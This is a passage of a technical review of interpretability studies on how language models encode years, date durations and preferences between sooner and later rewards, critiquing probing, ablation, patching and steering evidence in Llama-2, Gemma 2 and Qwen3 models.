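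The paper describes the Temporal Heads as "exclusively activated for temporal knowledge", but its results support a weaker word, such as "selective". The heads are exclusive only in that they scored below a chosen threshold on four kinds of undated fact. Removing them usually had a modest effect on recall of dated facts.

Park and colleagues also found more heads, including a0.h15, a20.h17 and a31.h25, when they accepted those that appeared in only 70% to 80% of the dated circuits. They call these backup temporal heads but did not test whether the backups take over from the main heads, as those in GPT-2 small do. If the backups do take over, the losses in the table understate how much the model relies on the main heads.

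### Years without numbers, and edited answers

A head that responds to "In 2004" might be responding to the digits. The Roman numeral and shape circuits are some evidence against this, since they involve numbers but did not contain the Temporal Heads. Park and colleagues also replaced the year with a description, such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". The same heads appeared in the new circuits, though more weakly and sometimes below the usual threshold. The circuits for presidents scored 40.3 for faithfulness, not far above the 37 that a circuit can score while keeping almost none of the logit difference. The heads attended to various words in the opening phrase. These results make a pure digit detector unlikely, but a head that carries any opening condition would behave the same way.

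The editing experiment is better evidence that particular heads matter. Llama-2 wrongly named Vladimir Putin as the president of Russia in 2009. Park and colleagues took the information that a head reads from the year in prompts the model answered correctly, such as "In 2009, the name of the president of South Korea was". They averaged this information, multiplied it by 1, 3 or 6, and added it at the year's position in the Russian prompt. The model then correctly named Dmitry Medvedev. They tried this with every head, and a18.h3 corrected the most answers. In Qwen1.5, a17.h15 did best, but in Phi-3, editing through a10.h13 had little effect.

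Both prompts in an edit concern the same year, so the edit may only amplify an existing signal. A stricter test would copy the head's output from a 2004 prompt into a 2009 prompt and check whether the model gives the answer for 2004. If it did, that would show that the head's output represents a particular year and doesn't only increase attention to the date.

### A year or any condition

The same swap could test whether a18.h3 carries only years or conditions in general. The prompts "In Spanish, the word for dog is" and "In French, the word for dog is" also begin with a phrase that selects one of several answers. If a18.h3 carried the language in these prompts, it would be a head for conditions in general, including years.

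*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) gives a fuller account of how the year in a prompt affects the answer. The researchers studied four newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They blocked attention to the year from different positions and found two routes by which the year influences the answer.

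On the first route, attention moves information about the year to the tokens of the subject's name in early to middle layers. Niwa and colleagues copied the activation at the end of the name from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another. This raised the logit of the first year's answer, lowered that of the second year's answer and hardly affected answers from other years. Adding only the average difference between the two years' activations, calculated from other people and organisations, recovered at most about a quarter of the effect. The model's representation at this stage is therefore closer to "Ronaldo in 2010" than to "Ronaldo" plus a general-purpose "2010". Park and colleagues had already found a hint of this, since restoring activations at the subject did the most to recover dated answers.

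On the second route, information about the year goes directly to the last position. When Niwa and colleagues transferred only this signal between prompts, the transfer closed 37% to 49% of the gap between the two answers, but at most 1% when they froze the MLP layers at the last position. The heads on this route carry the year to the last position, and the MLP layers turn it into a preference for an answer. The Temporal Heads attend strongly to the year, so they may belong to this route, in which case "routing" describes their role better than "recall".

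The effects of the two routes are roughly additive, and each route's share depends on the question. The route through the subject accounted for 64% to 75% of the combined effect for political offices but only 20% to 46% for sports teams. This may help explain why removing one or two heads has so little effect on average, and why the effect varies between subjects.

Niwa and colleagues also ranked heads by how much their attention to the subject changed when the year changed. Removing what the most year-sensitive heads read from the subject changed the model's top answer in 2% to 5% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for matched random heads and 52% to 67% for heads sensitive to the relation. This seems to count against Temporal Heads, but it doesn't test them directly, because it left intact whatever the heads read from the year itself.

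It is also unclear how far the signal represents time. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, studied prompts such as "In 1960 there", which OLMo2-7B should continue with "was". They found a single direction that controls the verb's tense. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from a prompt about another year, the tense changed to match that year. In early layers, values taken from four-digit numbers that were not dates had the same effect more than 90% of the time. At least in those layers, the model may represent a year just as a number that looks like a year.

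### Searching for the heads in other models

Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, repeated the search for Temporal Heads in three other models, with software adapted to their type of attention. They found three heads in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 0, 2 and 7, much earlier than in the original models, but no apparent Temporal Heads in Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.2 1B. This is evidence against the idea that language models generally have such heads, though it does not refute the results for Llama-2.

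Govindan and colleagues then used transcoders to study the MLP layers. In Gemma, they found 31 features in layers 4 to 7 that were active for every year they tested, with labels such as "years starting with the number 20". Reversing these features lowered the F1 score on questions about 2020 from 0.91 to 0.38, while reversing 31 random features lowered it to 0.74. In Qwen3-4B, however, random features did nearly as much damage as the selected ones, and in Llama 3.2 1B they did far more.

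They also found features in layer 14 of Gemma that respond to people, places and events from a particular period. The search for Temporal Heads had found that MLP layer in the circuits for both dated and undated facts, so comparing the two kinds of circuit would exclude it as general-purpose. Looking only for components that appear in one kind of circuit can therefore miss a component that processes both kinds of fact with different features.

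*Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) found that steering Llama-2 towards a given period works through its lower layers, whereas heads a15.h0 and a18.h3 are in the middle layers. The two results are compatible if early layers represent the period and later heads pass it on.

### The year as a retrieval key

In all of these experiments, the year works as a label. The model has several answers stored for Beckham's team, and "1999" selects one of them. Names like A, B and C would work equally well if the training data used them consistently. The task doesn't require the model to represent that 2004 came five years after 1999, or that Beckham stayed longer at one club than at another.

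The one sign of order in the ablation results is that Llama-2 was more likely to name the wrong president of South Korea for years close to a change of office. This is weak evidence that the model measures the distance between dates, because neighbouring years also appear together in text about a handover.

Testing the same heads for a role in temporal scale would require a different experiment. Researchers could give the model the start and end years of two jobs and ask which lasted longer. The prompt would supply every date, so the model would not need to recall any. If removing a15.h0 and a18.h3 still made the answers worse, but did not affect answers to similar questions about prices or distances, the heads would be contributing to a judgement about duration.

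## Counting the days between two dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes that read dates and places from the activations of Llama-2. They cautioned that this "does not imply the model actually uses these representations", according to *When and How Long?*, a May 2026 study that tested the difference between containing such representations and using them. The study's task requires the model to work out how far apart two dates are, which takes more than recalling a fact tied to a year.

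### Reading the date and removing it

The researchers asked language models questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" (the answer is 99). They mostly analyzed Gemma 2 2B, which answered 42% of the questions correctly.

They first trained a probe to read the day of the year from the residual stream. Like the earlier weekday probe, it predicted a point on a circle, but with 365 days instead of seven. At layer 1, the second of the model's 26 layers, the probe had an R-squared of 0.981, so it explained 98.1% of the variation in the points' coordinates.

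That score is less impressive than it looks. The days of one month cover only a twelfth of the circle, so a probe that identified only the month and always predicted its midpoint would score about 0.977. The same kind of probe scored 0.956 on an untrained Pythia-1.4B. Even an untrained network produces different activations for "March" and "June", and a probe can use that difference although the network has learned nothing about calendars.

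The researchers then looked for a subspace (a set of directions) that affects the answer, using a version of Distributed Alignment Search, or DAS. In its usual form, DAS is activation patching restricted to a subspace. It copies only part of the activation from a source prompt *s* into a base prompt *b*:

$$x_b \;\to\; x_b + U^\top U\,(x_s - x_b)$$

The rows of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, so $U^\top U x$ is the part of *x* that lies inside it. Training adjusts *U* until the patched model gives the answer that a proposed algorithm predicts. *When and How Long?* instead removes the subspace, with no source prompt:

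$$x \;\to\; x - U^\top U x$$

Removing the probe's subspace at layer 1 lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Removing a four-dimensional subspace found by DAS at the same layer lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%. The DAS result was similar in three other models:

| Model | Accuracy, intact | DAS subspace removed | Random subspaces removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 0% | 43.8% |
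| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 6% | 51.0% |

INLP and LEACE, two methods designed to erase readable information, changed Gemma 2 2B's accuracy by at most one point. This is good evidence that the model doesn't depend on the directions the probe reads at that layer. The model must still use the dates in some form, since it can't answer without them.

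### The angle between two subspaces

*When and How Long?* measures how far the probe's subspace lies from the DAS subspace with principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each further angle repeats the comparison among directions perpendicular to those already matched. If $U_P$ spans the probe's subspace and $U_M$ spans the DAS subspace, the cosines of these angles are the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $U_P U_M^\top$. The average angle between two *k*-dimensional subspaces is

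$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \arccos \sigma_i(U_P U_M^\top)$$

Random subspaces are almost perpendicular when there are many dimensions. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so in *d* dimensions each squared coordinate of a random unit vector averages 1/*d*. The vector's projection onto a fixed *k*-dimensional subspace therefore has an average squared length of *k*/*d*. For two random *k*-dimensional subspaces, the squared cosines of the principal angles also average *k*/*d*, which gives a typical angle of

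$$\arccos\sqrt{k/d}$$

Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. The formula gives 88.3 degrees for two-dimensional subspaces and 87.6 degrees for four-dimensional ones. The measured angles between the probe and DAS subspaces were 88.3 and 87.9 degrees, so the probe was no closer to the DAS subspace than expected by chance.

According to the study, training doesn't force the direction of a linear probe to match the direction to which the model's output is most sensitive. A linear probe for a property *z* points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbb{E}[xz]$, where *x* is the activation vector and Σ is its covariance, so its direction depends on how the activations vary with the property. An output *f* is most sensitive along the leading eigenvector of $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top]$, which depends on what the later layers do with the activations.

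But an angle near 88 degrees is weak evidence that a subspace has no function. The four directions in which the activations vary most lay 86.7 degrees from the DAS subspace, barely closer than chance, yet removing them lowered accuracy by 18.5 points. The ablation results are therefore much better evidence than the angle.

### A proposed circuit for durations

In the study's proposed mechanism, attention heads first connect dates one or two months apart, and MLP layers then turn the dates into a duration.

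To find the heads, the researchers averaged the model's activations for each day of the year. They calculated how strongly each head would attend from any day to any other, then averaged the scores for all pairs the same number of days apart. In Gemma 2 2B, 24 of the 208 heads strongly favoured a particular gap, and the favoured gaps clustered near 30 and 61 days in either direction. Thirty days is about one month, and 61 is the most common length of two consecutive months. The same gaps appeared in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and neither model favoured gaps of a week.

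From March 15th, a step of 61 days reaches May 15th and a step of 30 more reaches June 14th, eight days short of June 22nd. The proposed correction for month lengths in later MLP layers would add one of those days, because May has 31, but it doesn't explain how the model adds the other seven.

Removing any single head had no effect, but removing the ten strongest together lowered accuracy by 17.2 points. Most of the effect came from heads in layers 11 and 12, while six heads in layers 23 to 25 hardly mattered. The study doesn't compare this loss with the effect of removing ten other heads.

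There are other reasons to doubt that the scan finds the right heads. It flagged 133 heads in Pythia-1.4B before training and only 62 after, so a head can have a preferred gap without having learned calendar arithmetic. Attribution patching, which estimates each head's effect on the answer, produced a ranking whose correlation with the scan's was only 0.035. However, the 60 heads with the highest attribution included 58% of the scan's heads, about twice what would be expected by chance. The supplement is also inconsistent about where the heads are. It reports none after layer 15 in one passage but places seven of the top ten there in another.

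The researchers measured how much each MLP layer writes into the two subspaces. Layer 19 wrote 4.3 times as much into the probe's subspace as expected by chance, and layer 20 wrote 3.2 times as much into the DAS subspace. They interpret this as a change from "when" to "how long". However, the measurements came from 365 prompts, one for each calendar day, not from questions about two dates.

Ablation gives more direct evidence for the role of the MLP layers. Removing the output of any MLP layer from 18 to 24 made the right answer less likely, while removing the attention output of the same layers had little effect on average. One sparse autoencoder feature in layer 22 was most active for months with 31 days, weakly active for months with 30 and inactive for February. This feature could help correct for month lengths, though its automatic label is "law enforcement terms". Removing 15 features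 that distinguish months, one at a time, had almost no effect.

These results are reasonable evidence that certain heads and MLP layers affect answers about durations, but weaker evidence of a circuit, because the researchers did not measure its faithfulness.

### Use or damage

The main result depends on whether the search for the DAS subspace minimised or maximised the model's error with the subspace removed. The main text and pseudocode describe minimising it, which would find a subspace whose removal helps. The supplement's notation table describes maximising it. The supplement's training records also list negative values for a loss that can't be negative, which suggests that the researchers reversed the sign and maximised the error. The search therefore favoured any subspace whose removal made the answer worse, whether or not that subspace normally carries information about dates.

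Several results suggest that the removal does more than delete information. It increased the loss on the right answer by about 69 (in natural-log units), so the answer's probability fell by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 12.5. A model that had only lost the dates should still guess plausible numbers, but this one predicted something else with near certainty.

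The removal also disturbed the activation more than the random controls did, taking away about 19% of its length, compared with 4% for a random four-dimensional subspace. At layer 1, the sparse autoencoder features closest to the DAS subspace responded to forms of "to be" and were more active on ordinary sentences containing "is" than on questions about durations. The researchers regard these features as part of the question's grammatical frame.

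The damage was fairly selective, however. With the subspace removed, Gemma 2 2B still answered all 160 addition and counting prompts correctly, but its accuracy on 80 subtraction prompts fell from 37.5% to 27.5%. In a separate test, the model's most likely next word stayed the same on all the arithmetic and trivia prompts and on 85% of ordinary sentences.

Selectivity doesn't fully answer the objection, because a search for ways to break the model's answers to date questions should find directions that matter more for those questions than for others. A closer control would keep the dates and most of the wording but ask something else, such as which date comes first. If the model could still answer that question, the damage would be specific to calculating durations.

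The model's low baseline accuracy also limits the result. Gemma 2 2B gave the wrong answer to more than half of the original questions. On a second set of templates, it was right only 17.5% of the time, and removing the same subspace cut that to 8.5%. On a third set, it was never right. Any circuit behind these answers supports an unreliable skill that depends on how the question is phrased.

### Subspaces that open a new pathway

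Even a successful patch can be misleading about what a subspace does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first also holds the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always zero, but changing it would change the output. The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lies halfway between the first two units. Patching along $v$ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

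The patch makes *v* look like the direction that carries the input, even though the normal output depends only on the third unit. The patch works because the first unit's value differs between the inputs, and moving along *v* also changes the second unit, which is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

Removing a direction can mislead in the same way. Removing *v* from (1, 0, 1) changes the hidden units to (0.5, −0.5, 1) and lowers the output from 1 to 0. Removing the third unit would also lower the output to 0, so an ablation can't distinguish the real pathway from the artificial one.

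Makelov and colleagues also found an example in GPT-2 small, where they used DAS on the indirect object task to look for the direction that records which of the two names came first. Patching along the direction they found in MLP layer 8 reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they dropped the part of the direction that can't reach the layer's output, and patching the entire MLP layer slightly increased the logit difference. Patching along a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reduced the logit difference by 140.7% and reversed 74.8% of the model's answers. Without the part of that direction that the name-mover heads can't read, the reduction was still 127.5%.

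Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, rejected the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a faithful representation may include some of that variation. They also note that patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of GPT-2 small's answers, which they consider a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component can matter without reversing the answer, because several components often contribute to the same signal.

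Wu and colleagues also apply the test for illusions to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the real pathway. Removing the part of its direction (0, 0, 1) that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject the real pathway. But this result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define patching with unit vectors, and when (0, 0.4, 0.2) is rescaled to length 1, the output rises to 5 again. Rescaling also restores the full effect of the misleading direction, so the toy network can't show whether the test works.

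Despite their dispute, the two groups agree on some points. Wu and colleagues also found a direction for name order in the residual stream after layer 8, where patching produced the predicted answer about 70% of the time. They found almost nothing in the MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS in the residual stream and checking the result with evidence beyond its effect on the answer.

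*When and How Long?* follows the first recommendation, which makes an illusion less likely, but its further evidence is weaker than that for GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, the residual-stream direction was about 39 degrees from the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. In Gemma 2 2B, the DAS subspace for durations was 85.3 degrees from the directions in which small changes most affect the loss, only slightly closer than expected by chance. Removing those directions instead lowered accuracy by 6 points.

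The usual form of DAS would be a better test, because the patch would have to produce a specific new answer. Suppose the base question asks for the number of days from May 15th to June 22nd (38) and the source question asks for the number from March 15th to April 4th (20). If the subspace holds the duration, patching it should change the answer to 20. If it holds only the starting date, the answer should become 99, the number of days from March 15th to June 22nd. If patching merely breaks the calculation, the answer should be neither 20 nor 99.

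### When readable structure affects the answer

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, found a closer connection between what researchers can read from a model and what the model uses. They tested which geometric shape best fits a model's representation of dates, durations and other temporal expressions. For each proposed shape, they specified the distance $d(y_i, y_j)$ that should separate two values, then found a linear map *W* that minimises

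$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert W(x_i - x_j)\rVert^2 - d(y_i, y_j)^2\right)^2$$

The activations for the two values are $x_i$ and $x_j$. A circle would put December next to January, while a straight line would put them at opposite ends. The researchers compared the shapes by how well each map preserved the distances between held-out examples.

Each prompt described three people, and the model had to choose one. When the question was who did something first, dates fitted a circle best in all three main models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. When the question was who was born in a particular season, the same kind of date fitted separate clusters better. The models therefore seem to reorganise the information to suit the question.

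Adding noise to the subspaces that contained these shapes consistently made the answers worse, while equivalent noise in random subspaces had almost no effect. The models also tended to perform better when the shape fitted well. Fitting a shape is a form of probing, so these results are evidence that directions found by probing can affect what a model does. Gupta and Shenk report a gap between what can be read from heads that encode time horizon and what affects the model's behavior, but the size of this gap may depend on the task and layer.

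The results don't contradict *When and How Long?*, because choosing the earliest of three dates doesn't require calculating the number of days between them. A model could compare dates by their positions on a circle and use other directions for subtraction. Researchers could test this by removing the same circular subspace while the model performs each task.

One of the datasets comes closer to temporal scale. Its prompts describe workshops lasting from one day to four years and ask whose ends first. Tiblias and colleagues tested several shapes, including a logarithmic line, on which one day is as far from ten days as 100 days are from 1,000. A representation of temporal scale could plausibly have this form, since it has to cover everything from seconds to centuries. But the workshop prompts state each duration outright, so they can't show whether a model would place "boil an egg" and "raise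 a child" on the same line.

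## Choosing between sooner and later in Qwen3-4B

A model can represent how long something takes without using that information when it chooses between an earlier and a later reward. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the components responsible for such choices in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without first writing out its reasoning. They report that temporal preference is located mainly in attention layers 21 and 24 and a few late MLP layers. The evidence that these layers affect the choice is fairly good, but the study did not test whether they form a circuit.

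### Valuing a delayed reward

The study uses a standard model of choice from economics. The value of a reward *r* that arrives after a delay *t* is

$$V = \lambda(t)\, r$$

where λ(*t*) is the weight that the agent gives to rewards at that delay. The agent chooses the option with the higher value. Suppose λ is 0.9 for six months and 0.1 for ten years. Then $20,000 in six months is worth $18,000 and $500,000 in ten years is worth $50,000, so the agent waits. If the later reward is only $100,000, it is worth $10,000 and the agent takes the earlier one.

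Economists often describe how people value delayed rewards with a hyperbolic weight, λ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *kt*), where *t* is in days and a larger *k* means less patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimated *k* with a questionnaire of 27 choices between money today and more money later. The original version of Qwen3-4B had a *k* of 0.0025, compared with about 0.013 for people in an earlier study. At those rates, $100 due in 100 days is equivalent to $80 today for the model and about $43 for the people in that study.

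However, the result depended on the method. When the researchers instead varied each delayed reward until the model changed its answer, the median *k* for the same model was 0.018, which makes it look slightly less patient than people. When the model reasoned before answering, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. A single function λ therefore probably doesn't describe the model's choices, and a circuit that computed one would not explain all of these answers.

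A time horizon adds a deadline to the choice. If the agent must judge the outcome after two years, a reward that arrives in ten years should not count, however large it is.

### Prompts and search methods

The researchers used three kinds of prompt:

- **Short choices:** 500 explicit pairs of options contain time words, such as "Products we can ship this quarter" and "Technologies that matter in 20 years". Another 500 implicit pairs avoid them, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development".
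- **Investments:** 4,588 prompts ask the head of a household to choose between two sums of money that arrive at different times. Most include a deadline, from one second to five centuries.
- **Goals:** 160 pairs of prompts ask whether a goal is short-term or long-term. One pair contrasts cooking a warm dinner for the family with becoming a top chef in the city.

The goal prompts come closest to testing temporal scale, because the model has to use knowledge of the activity to infer how long each goal takes. They don't test the model's preferences.

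The study searched for the relevant components in five ways. Layer numbers run from 0 to 35.

| Method | Prompts | Strongest results |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Implicit choices | Residual stream at layer 26 |
| Attribution with EAP-IG | Short choices | Attention layer 24, MLP layers 31–35 |
| Attribution with EAP-IG | Investments | Attention layers 19–24, MLP layer 31 |
| Activation patching | 71 investment pairs | Attention layers 24 and 21, MLP layers 35 and 31 |
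| Activation patching | 160 goal pairs | Attention layers 24, 26 and 30, MLP layers 18 and 8–11 |

The best probe was 99.2% accurate, equivalent to one mistake on a test set of 120 answers. Probes were already about 80% accurate at layer 0, before the model had done much processing, so they could make much of the distinction from the wording of the options. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, accuracy fell to about 50% in every layer. This rules out the possibility that the probes could fit any labels, but not that they relied on wording.

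The layer 26 probe's transfer to the explicit pairs is better evidence. It scored above 95% on them, although its training examples contained no time words. It could still be detecting something other than time, since both sets of examples tend to pair the long term with strategy and the short term with day-to-day operations.

The attribution scores for the short choices have a different weakness. To make each corrupted prompt, the researchers swapped the labels of the two options but kept their order, so that the short-term option was (B) instead of (A). Both prompts therefore contain the same information about time. A component that represents each option's time horizon would have similar activations in both and receive a low score, while one that links the preferred option to its letter would receive a high score. The peak at attention layer 24 may partly reflect this link.

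### Patching the investment choices

Patching the investment prompts gives more direct evidence, because the researchers changed the model's activations and measured the effect on its choice. Noising the output of attention layer 24 removed about 56% of the difference in logits between the clean and corrupted prompts. The next largest effects came from attention layer 21 (about 31%), MLP layer 35 (about 27%) and MLP layer 31 (about 24%).

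Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe these four components as clearly separated from the rest, but they also report that the fifth, attention layer 30, had roughly half the effect of attention layer 24. That would put it close to the third and fourth. The figures are better evidence for a leading role for attention layer 24 than for a distinct group of four.

Denoising had a much smaller effect. For attention layer 24, the reported gap between the two effects was 0.39, so restoring the clean activation recovered only about 17% of the difference. The study attributes this pattern to redundancy, but redundant components normally produce the opposite pattern. The results instead suggest that the model needs several components together, including attention layer 24.

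Of the 71 pairs, 57 had a deadline in both prompts, ten had none, and four had a deadline in only one prompt. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared the first two groups, the late MLP layers had strong effects on prompts with deadlines but hardly any on prompts without them, where the effect of attention was concentrated in layers 21 and 22. The researchers suggest that the MLP layers process the deadline rather than the preference. Ten pairs are too few to establish this, but the comparison is a reason not to treat all four leading components as a general mechanism for preference.

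### Classifying goals

Attention layer 24 also had the largest effect among attention layers when the model classified goals. In layers 0 to 19, the effects of patching the residual stream were concentrated on the words of the goal, and in layers 12 to 26, on the words "short-term or long-term" in the question. From about layer 20, they appeared at the last token, where the model produces its answer. By layer 27, patching the last token restored 80% to 84% of the difference in logits.

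In the same experiment, the researchers found that MLP layers 8 to 11 also had an effect, which the preference experiments had not shown. The effect appeared only when they patched every token position at once, so these layers act on the text before the final token. These layers are a plausible place for the model to work out how long a goal takes. But the two goals in a pair also differ in meaning, so patching may only replace part of the meaning of "cook a warm dinner" with part of the meaning of "become a top chef". The researchers excluded layer 0 from their comparison for a similar reason.

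Vocabulary is another possible explanation. In 46% of the pairs, the long-term goal was to master a skill or reach the top of a profession, and words such as "top", "professional" and "master" were more common in long-term goals. A circuit that detects ambition could therefore do well on the goal task. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that such a circuit wouldn't also dominate choices between sums of money, which contain no such words. This makes a pure ambition detector unlikely at attention layer 24, but the argument doesn't apply to MLP layers 8 to 11, which stood out only in the goal task.

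The search also left out the model's errors, because the researchers patched only the 160 of the original 200 pairs that Qwen3-4B classified correctly. They judged 25 of the other pairs to be ambiguous. In the remaining 15, the model classified a clearly long-term goal, such as making glazed plates for a whole county, as short-term. Patching also showed that the model needed two to four more layers to suppress "short" when the answer was "long" than to suppress "long" when the answer was "short". It is unknown whether this difference causes the errors.

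### How localized the preference is

The methods agree on layers 17 to 35, which are 19 of the model's 36 layers. The narrower result for attention layer 24 is more informative, but that layer has 32 heads and the researchers patched its whole output. The effect could come from one head, a few working together, or small contributions from all 32.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the same mechanism a "highly diffuse circuit" in their appendix on attribution and "sparse" and "localized" in the one on patching. The difference partly reflects the size of the components. The attribution scores covered single heads and MLP neurons, and even the highest-scoring ones accounted for less than 1% of the total. The candidate subgraph contained about 0.125% of these nodes, or roughly 440. Patching compared whole layers, so hundreds of small contributions could add up to one large effect. Both descriptions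 can be accurate, but only the first concerns components small enough to make up a detailed circuit. The researchers leave open whether the diffuseness is real or a limitation of the method.

Results from other models also suggest that the computation is spread across layers. The researchers repeated the patching in nine Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Attention always mattered most about 60% to 70% of the way through the network, which matches layer 24 of 36. But the share of the difference that the best attention layer restored fell from about 0.9 in the smallest models to between 0.18 and 0.30 in those with at least 4 billion parameters. The scores for the smallest models are less reliable because some of those models barely distinguished the two prompts. Even so, the depth of the computation seems to vary much less across models than its concentration in a single layer.

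The same region also contains information unrelated to time preference. The researchers inserted errors into chains of mathematical reasoning and trained probes to detect whether an error had already occurred. In the reported layers between 19 and 31, the probes were 93.0% to 95.3% accurate. The error direction was almost perpendicular to the one for temporal preference, so the two properties are distinguishable. But finding temporal preference in these layers is weak evidence that they specialise in it, because many properties may be readable from the middle and upper layers of a language model.

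The five methods are also less independent than they appear. Attribution approximates patching, so the two should often agree on the same prompts. In every experiment except the probing, the model also had to choose between two possible answers, and attention layer 24 might carry the chosen answer to the end of the prompt whatever the question is about. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that the investment and goal tasks may share only this final step. The study doesn't include a comparison that would help settle this, such as patching the same layers while the model chooses the cheaper of two products.

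The researchers also did not run the subgraph with the rest of the model ablated. Each patching result comes from changing one type of component in an otherwise intact model, so the subgraph's faithfulness, completeness and minimality are unknown. They define a subgraph as the components whose patching or ablation shifts the preference, and say that they did not aim to isolate a minimal mechanism. They found a subgraph by that definition, but it does not meet most of the checklist for a circuit because the relevant tests are missing.

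### From a deadline to a choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues offer a partial account of how the computation might work. They examined one pair of investment prompts in detail. The model had to choose between $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years. It chose the larger sum when there was no deadline and the earlier one when the deadline was eight months.

Noising had the most effect at the words that state the deadline, and denoising had the most effect near the model's answer. Patching attention had almost no effect except near the answer. This suggests the model stores the deadline where it appears in the text and attention later retrieves it. Patching the residual stream before layer 20 restored almost none of the original choice, but by layer 24 it restored nearly all of it. This account is plausible, but it rests on one pair and doesn't explain how the model compares eight months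 with ten years.

The researchers also plotted the activations for all 4,588 investment prompts along the directions in which they varied most. At the marker that ends the user's turn, the activations were ordered roughly by deadline, from seconds to centuries, but those for different choices overlapped. Three tokens later, at the word "assistant", the two choices formed separate groups. The researchers conclude that, between these two tokens, attention turns a continuous representation of the time horizon into a choice.

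The plots are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. The choices were already separate in early layers at "assistant", and even at layer 0 one token later. Information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so early layers at one token cannot use what layer 24 computed at a previous token. The early separation must therefore come from features of the prompt that predict the choice, such as the wording of the deadline, and can't show that the model has already chosen. The ordering has a similar limitation. Every deadline is written as a number and a unit, so the ordering may not extend to activities whose length the model has to infer.

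### Choices that ignore the deadline

In a separate test, the researchers gave the model 960 versions of the investment choice. The earlier option always paid $20,000 in six months, and the later one paid $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the earlier option paid in time.

| Deadline | Chose the later option | Same choice when the options swapped places |
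|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 92% |
| 6 months | 0% | 100% |
| 1 year | 47% | 6% |
| 2 years | 50% | 0% |
| 5 years | 53% | 6% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% |

For the deadlines in the middle of the table, the model almost always chose whichever option came first. The results there were near 50% because the two orders were evenly mixed, not simply because the model was unsure. The size of the reward and the style of the labels made almost no difference.

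Other models did better on this test. When the deadline was between one and five years, Claude Opus 4.7 never chose the later option, and GPT-5.4 chose it at most 3% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' results to a fixed rule of choosing the earlier option for any deadline under ten years, so a perfect score doesn't prove that a model compares delivery dates with deadlines.

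These results limit what a circuit in Qwen3-4B could explain. The model answered correctly when the deadline matched one of the two delivery dates, which required only matching the words. It failed when it had to work out that ten years is longer than two. In those cases, a faithful circuit would have to reproduce the model's preference for the first option listed, which has nothing to do with time. The patching experiments may still have found components that respond to deadlines, but the model does not reliably use deadlines as the choice model requires.

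### Steering Qwen3-4B

To steer the model, the researchers subtracted the average layer 26 activation for short-term answers from the average for long-term answers. They scaled the result to length 1, multiplied it by a strength α and added it to the residual stream:

$$x \;\to\; x + \alpha\, \hat{v}$$

They then compared the log-probabilities the model gave to long-term and short-term answers on 20 new questions. The best setting, a strength of 50 at layer 22, raised the average difference from 0.17 to 1.39. This increase of 1.22 multiplies the odds in favour of the long-term answer by $e^{1.22}$, or about 3.4. These odds are an average per token, so the model did not necessarily choose the long-term answer 3.4 times as often.

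Steering also changed the advice the model wrote. With positive steering, it used more words about resilience and the future, and with negative steering, it focused on urgent steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers from −10 for short-term to +10 for long-term, and the largest average shifts were +2.7 and −5.7. Its instructions were to look for time-related keywords, so a change in vocabulary could account for some of the shift. In trial runs at a strength of 60, the text became incoherent.

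Steering worked best in layers 19 to 22, although the probe was most accurate at layer 26. The researchers suggest that the model computes the preference in the earlier layers and only holds the result in the later ones. A simpler explanation is that a vector added at layer 19 can influence more later layers than one added at layer 26. Another is that the residual stream tends to grow with depth, so a vector of the same length is a relatively larger change in an earlier layer.

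### Steering Qwen3-32B

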